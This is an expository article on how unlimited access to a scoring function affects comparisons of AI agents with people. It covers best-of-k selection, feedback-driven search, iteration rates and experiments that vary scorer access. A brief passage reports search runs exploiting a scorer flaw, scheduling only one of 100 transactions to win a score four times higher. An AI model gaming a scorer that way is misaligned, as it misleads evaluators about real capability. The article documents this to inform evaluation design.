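# Unlimited access to the scoring function when AI agents are compared with people

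## Scoring functions, agents and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and, often, with people. In many benchmarks, a program called the scoring function, or scorer, takes a candidate solution and returns a number for how good it is. Some benchmarks let participants run the scorer as often as they like while they work. A person who edits a solution, waits for the score and thinks about it may make a handful of scored attempts in an hour, while an AI agent may make dozens or hundreds. Researchers often compare the two at equal time, which means that both get the same number of hours. The agent's extra attempts may make that comparison unfair, or they may be part of the ability being tested.

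### Agents and scorers

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a code editor or a command line and using the output to choose its next step. The software that runs this loop is the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The harness strongly affects how many attempts an agent makes. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), in *ALE-Bench*, gave language models four hours on each of a set of optimisation problems. One model produced more than 100 programs in a simple loop of writing, scoring and revising, while a harness that developed many candidates in parallel produced about 1,000.

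What goes into a scorer depends on the task: a program, a file of predictions, a recording of a game. Most scorers first check that the solution is valid and then measure it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a set of 32 tasks in which agents have eight hours to make existing software run faster, computes its reward as

C × max(0, 1 − T/B),

where B is the running time of the original program, T is the running time of the agent's version, and C is 1 if that version passes the correctness checks and 0 if it fails them. A correct program that takes half the original time earns 0.5. A wrong program earns nothing, however fast it is. One request to a scorer during a run is a scorer query.

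Tasks of this kind are score-based, so another query can help even after a participant has a valid solution. This is not true of pass/fail tasks, such as those at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Each problem there has an intended solution, the judge marks a submission as correct or incorrect, and further queries are of no use once a program is correct. Imajuku and colleagues instead took their problems from the heuristic contests of AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions. In one of them, the program must plan a delivery route, and the score is the length of the route. Nobody can compute the shortest route in reasonable time, so another attempt may always improve the score, and participants have a reason to keep querying until the last minute.

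Researchers can turn a score-based task into a pass/fail one by setting a threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) did this with RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that hired experts had also attempted. An agent passed if it reached the average score of the people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This changes the form of the result, but the agent could still have queried the scoring function many more times than the people did to reach the threshold.

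### One hour by a person, one hour by an agent

In an invented task, a program takes 10.0 seconds to read a large file of delivery records and print a summary, and the participant has an hour to make it faster. The scorer compiles the participant's version, runs it on a fixed file and compares the summary with a correct one. It returns either an error or the running time.

A programmer queries the scorer at the start and gets a time of 10.0 seconds. She spends the next half hour reading the code and finding out which parts are slow. At minute 34 she tries a better way of looking up records, and the scorer returns an error. She fixes the mistake, and at minute 38 the time is 6.1 seconds. She then stops the program from reading the file twice, which brings the time down to 4.0 seconds at minute 46. Splitting the work across several processor cores makes it slightly slower, at 4.3 seconds, so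 she undoes that at minute 53. A last small change gives 3.6 seconds at minute 59, on her sixth query.

The agent reads the code in three minutes, makes its first query, and then tests one new version every minute until the hour is over. Of its 58 queries, one returns the starting time, 14 return errors, 31 return times no better than the best so far, and 12 return a new best time. Its final best time is 3.1 seconds.

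Under the formula from *Accelerate Bench*, the agent earns 0.69 and the programmer 0.64. But suppose the agent had reached only 5.2 seconds after its first six queries, for a reward of 0.48. It would then be ahead of the programmer given equal time but behind given equal queries. Both were hill-climbing, which means changing a solution step by step and keeping the changes that raised the score, but the agent took many more steps.

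A hiring test at the AI company Anthropic closely resembles the invented task. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how more than 1,000 applicants sped up a program for a simulated chip and were scored on the number of clock cycles it took. People typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem before optimising. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met the passing mark in under an hour and reached about 1,790 cycles in two, roughly the best human result within that limit. In a harness built to spend more computation on the problem, the same model reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in eleven and a half. A few weeks later, in *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, zijian-yi reported that a newer model, GPT-5.4, reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours, in a single session without such a harness.

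Queries alone did not produce Claude's result in the Anthropic case. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped partway through its session because it concluded, as most people do at that point, that memory speed made further progress impossible. It found a way around this limit only after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable. When Hume published these results in January 2026, the best human solution without a time limit was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced.

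Counts of how often people query a scorer are scarce. One comes from ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams of up to three have eight hours to speed up a web service. The 2026 organisers put no limits on the use of AI. According to *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, a review by one of the problem-setters (whywaita, 2026), the scorer ran 37,568 times and 662 teams completed at least one run. That is about 57 runs per team, or seven an hour, even though teams could use coding agents. The programs in *ALE-Bench* work out at more than 25 an hour for the simple loop and about 250 for the larger harness. These rates are not a clean comparison of people with agents, because the tasks differ and the ISUCON scorer had to put a whole web service under load for a minute each time. They do give an idea of the range of iteration rates (scored attempts per hour) that a comparison may have to deal with.

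### What a benchmark exposes

"Access to the scorer" can mean access to its code, to its output on practice data, or to its output on the data that decides the result.

Participants who have the scorer's code can run it on their own machines, on their own inputs, as often as their hardware allows, and the organisers cannot count the runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest for coding agents in which the scorer's configuration is public, the test tasks are secret and each team may submit once a day. A team can rebuild the scorer, but its copy may differ from the official one in ways that cause no visible failure.

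Output on practice data shows participants whether they are moving in the right direction, but not what their final result will be. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a slow but correct program and a test script to check its changes with. The agent cannot access the validation inputs, the target speed-up or the program that measures the final speed-up. The agents in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which wrote fast low-level programs for graphics chips, likewise worked only from their own timings and never saw an official score. Official results still influenced the search, because the people in charge watched the public standings and moved computing capacity to problems where their agents were close behind the leader.

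Output on the data that decides the result is the most valuable of the three, because every query shows the participant that result. In AtCoder's short heuristic contests, which last about four hours, participants see their score on a secret set of inputs after each submission, and that score is also their result. For the long contests, which last one to two weeks, AtCoder reruns the final programs on a larger set of different inputs.

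The feedback score is the score a participant sees while working, and the final score is the one that counts in the comparison. The two are the same in AtCoder's short contests but differ in the long ones. A limit on queries may cover only some of the feedback. For example, the rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* require five minutes between submissions, but AtCoder's heuristic contests normally come with a generator of test inputs, and participants can score programs on those as often as they like.

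### Exact scorers and estimates

Some scorers directly measure the quantity that the task is about. Anthropic's simulated chip returns the same cycle count each time it runs the same program. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), in which agents try to finish video games as fast as possible, counts frames. Both measurements are exact. Running time on real hardware is nearly as exact. *Accelerate Bench* timed unchanged programs again on three tasks, and the results stayed within 2 per cent of the original, while the benchmark's target is a speed-up of 25 per cent.

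Other scorers estimate a quantity from a sample. For example, a model's accuracy on a test set is an estimate of its accuracy on all the cases it might be given. If the true accuracy is p and the test set holds n independent cases, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 80 per cent and 1,000 cases, that is about 1.3 percentage points, so the measured accuracies of two equally good models can easily differ by a point or two.

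Scores can also vary by chance when the test cases stay the same, because agents behave differently from run to run. *Contain, Conform, Compare* describes a contest whose public leaderboard shows how many of 58 secret tasks an agent solves. A single score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks, so the difference between two scores from the same agent has a standard deviation of about two. A two-task rise after a team changes its agent is therefore very weak evidence that the change helped.

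Repeated queries therefore cause different problems with exact and estimated scorers. With an exact scorer, a cut in a program's running time from 3.6 to 3.1 seconds is real whether it took two attempts or fifty, and the only doubt is how to compare the participant with someone who had fewer attempts. With an estimated scorer, the score itself can be misleading. A participant who scores many versions and keeps the highest is choosing partly for quality and partly for luck, and the luck will not carry over to new data. This is one form of overfitting to the scorer, which means raising the feedback score in ways that do not hold up elsewhere.

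Whether a scorer is exact also depends on the claim it is used to support. In the invented task, the scorer is nearly exact for the one file of delivery records it uses. But that file is a sample of one for the claim that the program is now faster on delivery records in general, and an agent could use its 58 queries to find tricks that work only on that file.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is a set of people's results that researchers compare with an agent's score. Past contest entrants are the cheapest source, because their scores already exist. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, compares agents with people who entered contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Imajuku and colleagues place an agent's program in the ranking of a past AtCoder programming contest. These entrants worked with the rules and tools of their time, and researchers can only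 try to reproduce those conditions for the agent.

Live contestants work on a new problem at the same time as the agent. OpenAI entered an agent in AtCoder's 2026 finals, and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it beat all the human finalists. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) ran a system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The system scored 535.4 points out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. Unlike an equal number of hours, a cap on submissions limits both sides equally.

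Hired experts work on the benchmark's own tasks, under conditions the researchers choose. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an evaluation organisation, used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most projects can afford far less. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and conditions as close to the agent's as practical.

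Reports of human baselines often omit relevant testing conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those gave people's time limit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and external tools. The programmer and the agent in the invented task meet that standard, yet one made nearly ten times as many queries as the other.

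Human results are also becoming harder to define because people now work with AI models. The best two-hour score by a person on Anthropic's test came from someone who relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a script with one of two AI models. Those with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. A person who works this way gains some of the agent's speed at iterating, and the human baseline rises with the quality of the assistant.

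### What the difference in scores measures

If AI agents and people can both query the scoring function without limit, but one side queries many times faster, the difference between their final scores may partly reflect query speed rather than skill at the task.

An equal-time comparison between agents and people may measure the number of attempts as well as skill. Imajuku and colleagues suspected this when the agents of 2025 did better in short contests than in long ones. In four hours, a person might explore only a few approaches, while an agent can try so many that it may win through the number of attempts. In the long contests, people had time to work out more sophisticated solutions, which were harder for the agents to match. If so, an equal-time comparison favours the agent, and a fair one would have to account for the number of queries.

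The other answer is that working fast is part of being good at the task. Someone who needs a faster program by the evening cares about its speed and cost, and has no reason to mark it down for taking 58 attempts. The ISUCON organisers discussed banning or restricting AI, and worried that the contest might come down to who spent the most on coding agents. They allowed everything, partly because a complete ban was impractical, but mainly because they felt that in ISUCON any method is allowed and the fastest should win.

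## How more scored attempts raise a result

In the invented task, the agent made 58 queries in its hour and the programmer made six. The extra queries help partly through selection. The agent keeps its best version, and the best of 58 is usually better than the best of six, even if the agent learns nothing from one version to the next. Feedback adds to this, because each score can help the agent decide what to try next. The iteration rate limits how much either effect can improve the result in an hour.

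### The best of k attempts

A best-of-k result is a participant's best score from k separate attempts. If an agent passes a pass/fail task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), Kim, Wilf and colleagues asked agents to write a missing function in a research paper's published code, run the paper's experiment and reproduce its result. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 35.3 per cent of the tasks with one attempt and 48.2 per cent with five. If the agent had had the same 35.3 per cent chance on every task, five attempts would have solved 89 per cent. The real figure is much lower because the tasks differ in difficulty, and more attempts help little on tasks the agent almost always fails. Reaching 48.2 per cent requires a perfect scorer to pick out the successful attempt.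 When the model had to choose among its own answers, it achieved only part of the gain.

On a score-based task, the gain depends on how widely the attempts vary. Suppose that the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of k attempts is then μ + m(k)σ, where

m(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the density of the standard normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integral multiplies the value x of one attempt by its density and by the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fall below x. The factor k is there because any of the attempts may be the best. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives twice this integral for the distance between the lowest and the highest value. Michelen points out in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal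 Number of Balls* (2019) that nobody seems to know a closed formula for general k, so people compute the values numerically or approximate them.

The best-known approximation is √(2 ln k). The table compares it with values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which gives exact figures up to k = 200 and a fitted formula for k = 300.

| Attempts (k) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | √(2 ln k) | Error of the approximation |
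|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.89 | 49% too high |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 28% too high |
| 58 | 2.31 | 2.85 | 24% too high |
| 300 | 2.88 | 3.38 | 17% too high |

The approximation is always too high because it is an upper bound. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. Let X₁ to X_k be standard normal scores with maximum M, and let δ be any positive number. Since e^(δM) is one of the terms e^(δXᵢ), it cannot exceed their sum. Each term has expected value e^(δ²/2), so the expected value of e^(δM) is at most k·e^(δ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e^(δE[M]) is no larger than that expected value. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/δ + δ/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The proof does not assume independence, so the bound also holds for attempts that resemble one another.

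*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a much closer approximation for practical use, (0.2069 ln ln k + 0.942)⁴. It covers sample sizes from 2 to 100 million and equals 2.04 at k = 30 and 2.88 at k = 300.

Selection therefore gives an advantage, but it grows slowly. Going from 30 attempts to 300 raises the expected best by only about 0.8 standard deviations. If the programmer and the agent in the invented task had made independent attempts with the same spread, the agent's 58 attempts would have given it an advantage of 1.04 standard deviations over her six. That would have been enough for an agent whose average attempt was one standard deviation worse than hers to draw level with her, but not for one whose average was two standard deviations worse.

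The gains in this calculation scale with σ, and in real searches σ can be almost zero. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, ran three automatic search methods 40 times each on the same tasks, with 200 attempts per run. They worked out the expected best of any smaller number of runs without assuming a normal distribution. If the 40 results are in order from lowest to highest, the i-th is the best of a random group of k with probability C(i−1, k−1)/C(40, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. On a data-transfer task, going from one run to 40 raised the expected best score by 53 per cent for one method, EvoX, and by 6 per cent for another, AdaEvolve. EvoX was the worst of the three methods with one run and the best with 40. On a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX gained less than 0.01 per cent, because nearly all its runs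 ended at the same score.

### What each score adds

Suppose a program has 20 on/off settings, and one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is best. A participant who tries them in random order needs about half a million queries on average to reach the best one. But if each setting affects the score independently of the others, the participant can score the starting combination, then switch one setting at a time and keep each switch that raises the score. This finds the best combination in 21 queries. If each correct setting is worth one point, the best of 21 random combinations would score about 14 out of 20.

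Real agents gain less from feedback than this ideal case suggests. In *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), agents adjust the settings of machine-learning experiments, such as how fast a model learns. The agent sees the result of a starting run and then makes five successive changes. A score of 0 means that the final result equals the starting one, and a score of 1 means that it reaches the result reported for the original code. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B averaged 0.148 when it saw the results and logs after each change, and 0.052 when it saw only those of the starting run. The benchmark scores the last attempt, not the best, so the difference does not come from selecting the best of several attempts. However, this comparison covers a single model with only five attempts per task.

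In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found several tasks where feedback added little or nothing. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate search system that builds new programs from its earlier ones, with a language model that wrote many programs independently and submitted them all to the scorer. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A third method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. On ten AtCoder problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

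ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so chance could have reversed some of these results. They still make sense for language models, because each program from a good model already reflects a great deal of knowledge about the task, unlike a random combination of 20 settings. The model therefore has less to learn from the scores. Picking the best program from the independent attempts still required the scorer. *OPT-BENCH* (2026) includes this comparison in its method, counting the tasks on which an agent with access to its earlier results beats the same agent making attempts without memory.

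### Hill-climbing and evolutionary search

An agent that hill-climbs repeats a short loop. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, wrote it out for agents whose task is to improve the code of another agent:

1. The agent reads the current code, some sample tasks and the records of earlier runs.
2. It thinks of a change and edits the code, and the harness saves the new version.
3. The scorer runs the new version, and the harness adds one to the count of queries.
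4. If the score has fallen, the agent may restore the previous version.
5. The loop ends when the agent has used up its query budget, a fixed limit on the number of queries. The result is the version with the highest score of the whole run.

The last two steps matter because many edits make a solution worse. *Accelerate Bench* analyzes 70 cases in which an agent replaced one correct program with another. The new program was faster than the one before it in 36 cases and faster than all earlier ones in 26. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents repeatedly revise the data used to train a model. Of 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended on a worse attempt, and the other five returned to that score. An agent that submitted its latest version would often lose progress, so even a search that relies on feedback needs selection.

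Hill-climbing can also get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists further away. The programmer's failed attempt to use several processor cores might have worked once she had reorganised the data, but she would have had to accept a slower program for a while to find out.

Settings that interact cause a similar problem. If two of the 20 settings help only when both are on, switching on either one alone doesn't raise the score, so the hill-climber leaves both off. Testing all pairs takes another 190 queries, and testing all groups of three takes 1,140. An agent can sometimes avoid these queries by reading the code and working out which changes need to be made together.

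Noise makes the hill-climber keep some bad changes and reject some good ones. Suppose each setting is worth one point and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a comparison is wrong about 24 per cent of the time. With 20 settings, that is roughly five mistakes. Running each version four times and averaging the scores cuts the error rate to about 8 per cent but uses four times as many queries.

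Evolutionary search keeps many solutions at once to avoid local optima. It starts with one program or a few. At each step, the search software picks an earlier program, usually based on both its score and how much it differs from the others, and shows it to the language model, often along with several more. The model writes a new program, the scorer runs it, and the software adds it to the collection, from which weaker programs may be dropped. A program with a mediocre score can therefore still lead to a better one. The larger harness of Imajuku and colleagues similarly develops several variants of each promising program at once, so that one disappointing score does not end a line of work.

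A long stretch without progress is weak evidence that a search is finished. *OptiCom* (2026), which tests a search system on 32 groups of tasks, describes one run in which the task was to place points in a triangle. The best score was about 0.774 after two iterations and had hardly changed after eight. It then rose to 0.961 by iteration 13 and stayed there until the run ended at iteration 30.

### A measured curve

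*Frontier-Eng* (2026) contains one of the longest measurements of how scores grow with the number of evaluations. Its 47 engineering tasks include charging a battery quickly without damaging it and designing a lightweight tower that can bear its load. Each task starts from a valid but simple design. *Frontier-Eng* ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program, for 500 iterations per task and recorded every iteration that set a new best score.

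The best score improved at least once on all 47 tasks, and seven times on the median task. The rate of new best scores fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the iteration number, and most came in the first 30 iterations. The improvements also shrank, with the second on a task typically about half the size of the first, the third about a third, and so on. The developers concluded that iterations beyond about 50 to 100 brought almost no further improvement.

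We can use these two patterns to roughly estimate the whole curve. If the chance of a new best at iteration t is 1/t, the expected number of new bests is 4.0 after 30 iterations and 6.8 after 500, which fits the median of seven. If the improvements have sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first four add up to 2.08 and the first seven to 2.59. The first 30 iterations would therefore produce about 80 per cent of the gain from all 500.

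Blind sampling would also produce the 1/t pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that the model learned from its scores. Among t independent attempts of the same average quality, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one sets a new best with probability 1/t. A second experiment, on ten of the tasks, gives better evidence of learning. The developers divided 256 iterations among several separate searches, kept the best result, and set the highest score on each task to 1.

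| Separate searches | Iterations in each | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

If the attempts had been independent, dividing them would have made no difference, because the best of 256 is the same however they are grouped. The drop to 0.91 is a sign that later attempts built on earlier ones.

There is no general rule for how many queries an agent can use well, because some searches keep improving for much longer than others. When Oved and colleagues used a tenth of their full budget on the request-scheduling task, EvoX did best with four searches of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 searches of 22 iterations. On another task, AdaEvolve stopped improving after 40 iterations.

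Early gains can also be large because the first attempt was poor. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), nine models designed trading strategies. They scored 43.55 on average when they could test and revise, and 36.47 when they had one attempt. Gains for individual models ranged from 0.69 to 18.99 points. Most of the progress during the runs came from fixing an obvious fault in a weak first strategy, and in four of the nine runs the best strategy was the second one tried. A person who thinks for longer before the first query may avoid such faults, in which case the agent's first few extra attempts only bring it level with the person.

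### Attempts per hour

A simple model shows when an agent can make many more attempts than a person. Suppose that a person thinks for h minutes before each attempt, an agent for a minutes, and that the scorer takes e minutes. In T minutes the person makes T/(h + e) attempts and the agent makes T/(a + e). The agent therefore gets

(h + e)/(a + e)

times as many attempts. When scoring takes no time, this is h/a, the ratio of their thinking times. As scoring becomes slower, the ratio falls towards 1, because both of them spend most of their time waiting.

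The figures below are invented. They assume the person thinks for 15 minutes per attempt, the agent thinks for one minute, and both have eight hours. The last column applies the best-of-k calculation to the completed attempts, as if both participants made independent attempts with the same average quality and spread.

| Scoring time (e) | Person's attempts | Agent's attempts | Ratio of rates | Agent's lead from selection, in standard deviations |
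|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 32 | 480 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 5 minutes | 24 | 80 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| 60 minutes | 6 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

With these thinking times, the agent makes at least twice as many attempts as the person only if scoring takes 13 minutes or less. The agent's extra attempts are therefore a much bigger problem for equal-time comparisons when scoring is quick, as with a simulated chip or a short program, than when each attempt means training a model for an hour.

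The formula assumes nobody works while the scorer is running. If both participants can prepare the next attempt during that time, each attempt takes as long as preparation or scoring, whichever is slower, and the ratios in the table become 15, 3 and 1. The formula also treats all attempts as equally useful. Fifteen minutes of thought may produce a much better attempt than one minute, which would shrink or eliminate the agent's lead in the last column.

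Cost can limit the number of scored attempts even when time does not. When researchers use a search program to design agents, each score requires running a candidate agent on a whole set of questions. Gideoni and colleagues put the usual cost at $1 to $10 per candidate, and estimated that one earlier project spent $300 on about 50 candidates.

### Parallel copies

Slow scoring keeps the number of attempts by an agent and a person close, unless the agent's operator runs several copies at once. In the invented example where scoring takes an hour, 16 copies would make 112 attempts in eight hours, while the person would make six. The agent's lead from selection would rise from 0.08 standard deviations to about 1.3. This requires enough hardware to run 16 scorers at once. A person with the same hardware could also submit several versions at a time, but would still have to think of them all.

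In *Frontier-Eng*, 16 short searches did worse than a single long one because copies that do not share their results cannot learn from one another. But the 16 searches can run at the same time, which gives 91 per cent of the score in about a sixteenth of the hours. If every copy instead runs for the full time, the extra copies cannot lower the best score and often raise it. An equal-time comparison does not account for the number of copies. Gideoni and colleagues found the same trade-off on mathematical problems. The two simple methods, which could run many programs in parallel, took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

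More copies also make it more likely that one of them finds a flaw in the scorer. In one task that Oved and colleagues used, a program has to schedule 100 database transactions in as little time as possible. The scorer did not check that the schedule included every transaction, and two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited this. The best program scheduled only one transaction and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. A best-of-40 result was certain to include this flaw, whereas a single run would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

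### When extra attempts add little

Many attempts may be variations on one idea. If the scores of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, each score consists of a part that all the attempts share and a part of its own. Choosing the best attempt improves only the second part, so the expected gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, 30 attempts raise the expected best score by 1.02 standard deviations instead of 2.04, about as much as four independent attempts would. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, notes in passing that independence is the most favourable case when the number of attempts is large. An agent that makes 480 small adjustments to one approach may therefore gain less than a person who tries six different approaches.

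The task itself may limit how far a score can improve. On one of the nine mathematical problems, where lower scores are better, all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested reached 0.3521 but no better. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The researchers' change improved the score more than any choice of search method had. Once a person and an agent have both reached such a limit, the agent's remaining queries cannot improve its score.

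Some agents make poor use of their tests. In *Accelerate Bench*, the model Hy3 spent the largest share of its late actions, 21.7 per cent, on testing, but it reached the target speed-up in only 16 of 96 runs, fewer than any other model. Across all models, 37.1 per cent of runs in which the agent timed its program reached the target, compared with 11.5 per cent of runs without timing. Most of this gap came from differences between models and between tasks. After the benchmark's developers adjusted for both, the difference in reward was 4.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.0 to 12.8, so timing may have made no difference.

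## Experiments that change access to the scorer

In the invented task, the agent and the programmer differed in skill as well as in the number of queries, so the result cannot isolate the effect of the extra queries. To measure that effect, researchers can run the same model on the same task with more and with less access to the scorer. The published experiments of this kind have produced very different results. On a short video-game level, extra queries cut the agents' completion times to between a fifth and a quarter of what they were with fewer queries. On a set of scientific tasks, a scoring tool raised the average result by 3 per cent for one model and 12 per cent for another. At a programming contest, raising the submission limit from 50 to 10,000 improved the result from middling to gold-medal level.

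### A game level with 200 scores or 40,000

The largest effect comes from *SpeedrunBench*. In most of its experiments, the agent writes a list of button presses, one for each frame of the game, and submits it instead of playing live. The game then replays the list, and the agent learns how many frames the character took to reach the goal or, if the character failed, how far it got. The agent can do this once per turn for 200 turns.

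Many runs start from a seed, an existing list that reaches the goal slowly. The seed for the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, takes 9,498 frames. It came from a run in which the model GPT-5.6-sol played live by looking at the screen. The developers then let agents test up to 200 candidate lists within each turn before submitting one. This raised the maximum number of scored attempts from 200 to about 40,000, while the models, the seed and the number of turns stayed the same. The table shows how many frames each model needed to finish the level, so lower is better. The last column comes from a separate experiment without a seed.

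| Model | Slow seed, one score per turn | Slow seed, up to 200 tests per turn | No seed, one score per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,847 | 1,918 |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 1,930 | 2,432 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 2,009 | 1,980 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,228 | never finished |

With the extra tests, the models needed 4.0 to 5.1 times fewer frames. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7 per cent, or about two seconds, of the human record.

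However, the last column suggests that much of this gain came from escaping a bad starting point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished 7,510 frames sooner when the seed was removed, and 7,581 frames sooner when the extra tests were added to a seeded run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with neither the seed nor the extra tests than with both. The slow seed was a local optimum. With one score per turn, all seven models that started from it ended within 12 per cent of its time, although most of them could find a far faster route when they had to build their own.

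A participant who starts with nothing may therefore gain much less from extra queries. Compared with the unseeded runs, the extra tests reduced the number of frames by 4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 21 per cent for Kimi K3, and did not help DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These estimates are rough because the developers gave the extra tests only to agents with a seed. GLM 5.2, however, could not finish the level without a seed, and with one it needed the extra tests to come close to the record.

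The experiment also holds the number of turns equal, but not the hours worked. An agent that runs 200 tests in a turn uses more time and computation, so some of the gain may come from working longer.

### What the human records measure

The longest run was on the first level of Super Mario Land, a Game Boy game. GLM 5.2 started from a person's run of 6,017 frames and cut it to 5,643 with one score per turn and to 2,314 with the extra tests, within 3 per cent of the human record. The best result by any model without the extra tests was 2,835 frames, by Claude Opus 5 without a seed. GLM 5.2 tested about 220,000 lists in about 114 hours, or 32 a minute. Since 200 turns of 200 tests allow only 40,000, this run apparently had more turns as well, so the SuperTux comparison better isolates the effect of the extra tests.

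At record pace the Super Mario Land level takes about 37 seconds, so a person would need about 2,300 hours of continuous play to make 220,000 attempts at that pace. But neither side had a limit on attempts, and the human record is also the best of a large and unknown number, because players have been refining their routes through this game for decades.

The bigger difference is that the record holders played in real time and had to get every button press right as they made it. The agents edited their lists offline, so they could keep a perfect first ten seconds while they worked on the eleventh. The Super Mario Land record also comes from the opening of a twelve-minute run through the whole game, so the player had more to think about than the first level.

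Tool-assisted runs, in which people edit button presses frame by frame, would be a closer human baseline. *SpeedrunBench* gave GPT-5.6-sol a 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Brothers as its seed. After 200 turns, the agent had cut three frames from the run's 18,834. Speedrunners have since replaced the 2003 run with better ones.

Agents have been given the extra tests only on short levels. In longer games they had one score per turn and barely improved on their seeds. The improvement was at most 1 per cent in Pokémon, for example, and there was none in 100 turns of Civilization. It is unclear whether 200 tests per turn would change this. A longer game takes longer to replay, and each edit can break more later steps.

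### A scoring tool for scientific tasks

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Its agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find a published specialist model, work out how to run it and use it to answer a scientific question. The four tasks were estimating the redshift of galaxies (a measure of their distance) from images, recognising the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, predicting how RNA molecules fold, and answering multiple-choice questions on astronomy. On the astronomy questions, the specialist model was worse than the agent's own language model.

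For the three tasks with a better specialist, Wiedmann and colleagues measured the share of the gap that the agent closed:

G = (S − B)/(R − B),

where S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model alone and R is the score of the specialist model when the researchers ran it themselves. An agent that does no better than the language model alone gets 0, and one that matches the specialist gets 1.

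The researchers then gave agents an "oracle", a tool that scored the current answer against the test labels whenever the agent called it, so agents could see their final score while they worked. The researchers ran two models through every combination of instructions, time limits and other settings, with five runs of each, for a total of 4,800 runs with the tool.

| | Qwen-122B, no tool | Qwen-122B, tool | Step-3.7-Flash, no tool | Step-3.7-Flash, tool |
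|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gap closed | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.865 | 0.889 |
| Accuracy on astronomy questions | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.677 | 0.721 |
| Average time per run, seconds | 346 | 453 | 369 | 455 |
| Average cost per run, dollars | 0.245 | 0.358 | 0.126 | 0.177 |

On the three tasks with a better specialist, the tool closed 57 per cent of the gap left by Qwen-122B and 18 per cent of the gap left by Step-3.7-Flash. Runs with the tool on these tasks also took 23 to 31 per cent longer and cost 40 to 46 per cent more, so the gain again includes the effect of working longer. The scores also exclude every run that ran out of time before submitting an answer. Because calls to the tool take time, the tool may have changed which runs count.

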